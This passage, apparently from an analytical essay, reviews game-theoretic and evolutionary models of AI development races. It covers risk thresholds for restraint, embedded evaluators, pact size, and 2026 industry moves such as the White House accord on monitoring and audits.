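- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the companies can't sustain a slower pace, because each would do better by racing whatever the other did.
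- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above 10 percent, racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the threat of renewed racing can sustain an agreement if each company soon notices when the other breaks it. With a discount rate of 12 percent and a risk of 6 percent a year, restraint survives if a company can hide its progress for no more than about three years. At a risk of 5.2 percent, the limit is about seven months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's internal models before release. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

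This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose once and can't react, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. If companies can respond to each other over years, the same knowledge deters them from breaking an agreement.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic and describes players who race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This is probably because they have more to lose by coming second. They may regard it as infinitely bad, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies lose only some of their profits.

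Publishing research could also remove the reason to race. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding immediately slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### What small numbers make fragile

Agreement is easier among few companies partly because fewer have to keep their word. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent in a pact of three but only 39 percent in a pact of nine.

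Yet with only three companies, each breach does more damage because it involves a third of the industry. If the agreement is enforced by the threat to resume racing, a single breach can also end it for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes breaches harder to detect.

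A careful company also can't do much alone. In Gan's example, if one of three companies slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it falls to 6 percent if all three slow down.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that whether it pauses depends on its lead over competitors. This looks like one company's best response to competition. It isn't selection, because no company grew, shrank or copied another, and it isn't quite reciprocity, because the condition is how far ahead Anthropic is, not whether its rivals also hold back. The policy has some logic, since a company that is behind doesn't make the most capable model any safer by pausing. But if every company waits for a large lead, none will pause in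 a close race, and in November 2026 three companies each led at least one broad comparison.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Anthropic also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This is the clearest case of reciprocity, although so far the two companies have exchanged only promises. The pledges do not limit how fast either company develops AI, but they could still matter if the evaluators made it harder to hide a breach of a later agreement.

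The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September was closer to bargaining. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have independent board members review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the text as a single page. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation in favour of self-policing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

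The accord contains promises but no penalties, so it lacks one of the two things that made commitments effective in the evolutionary model. It also has no terms on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but in Gan's three-company example, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power reduces the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies respond by racing faster. With the same safety research under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

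CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Deadlines make it easier to see who has kept a promise. Some pressure may also come from the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If it treated a broken public commitment as deception, breaking the accord would carry a penalty, though nothing in the accord provides for this.

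### Whether evolutionary models suit deliberate choices

None of these events clearly shows selection, which is a reason to doubt that evolutionary models are a good guide here. Selection works through many rounds of success and copying, whereas a handful of executives may make only a few such decisions in a year. They can foresee a race and hold back to avoid it. They can also change the rules by agreeing on inspections or asking for a law, while the strategies in an evolutionary model can only spread or disappear under fixed rules.

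The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han partly supports this doubt. Their evolutionary model reproduced the overall pattern of unsafe moves, but it fitted best when selection was very weak and players often tried strategies at random. Payoffs then had little influence on which strategy spread, so the fit is weak evidence that selection produced the behaviour.

Foresight doesn't remove the dilemma, though. The companies in Gan's model and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose deliberately, and they still race. Selection may also affect who gets to choose. If investors, customers and staff leave companies that wait, the executives who still run leading companies will tend to be those least willing to wait. An agreement that reduces its members' sales every year would have to withstand that pressure for as long as it lasts, even if every company signed it in good faith.
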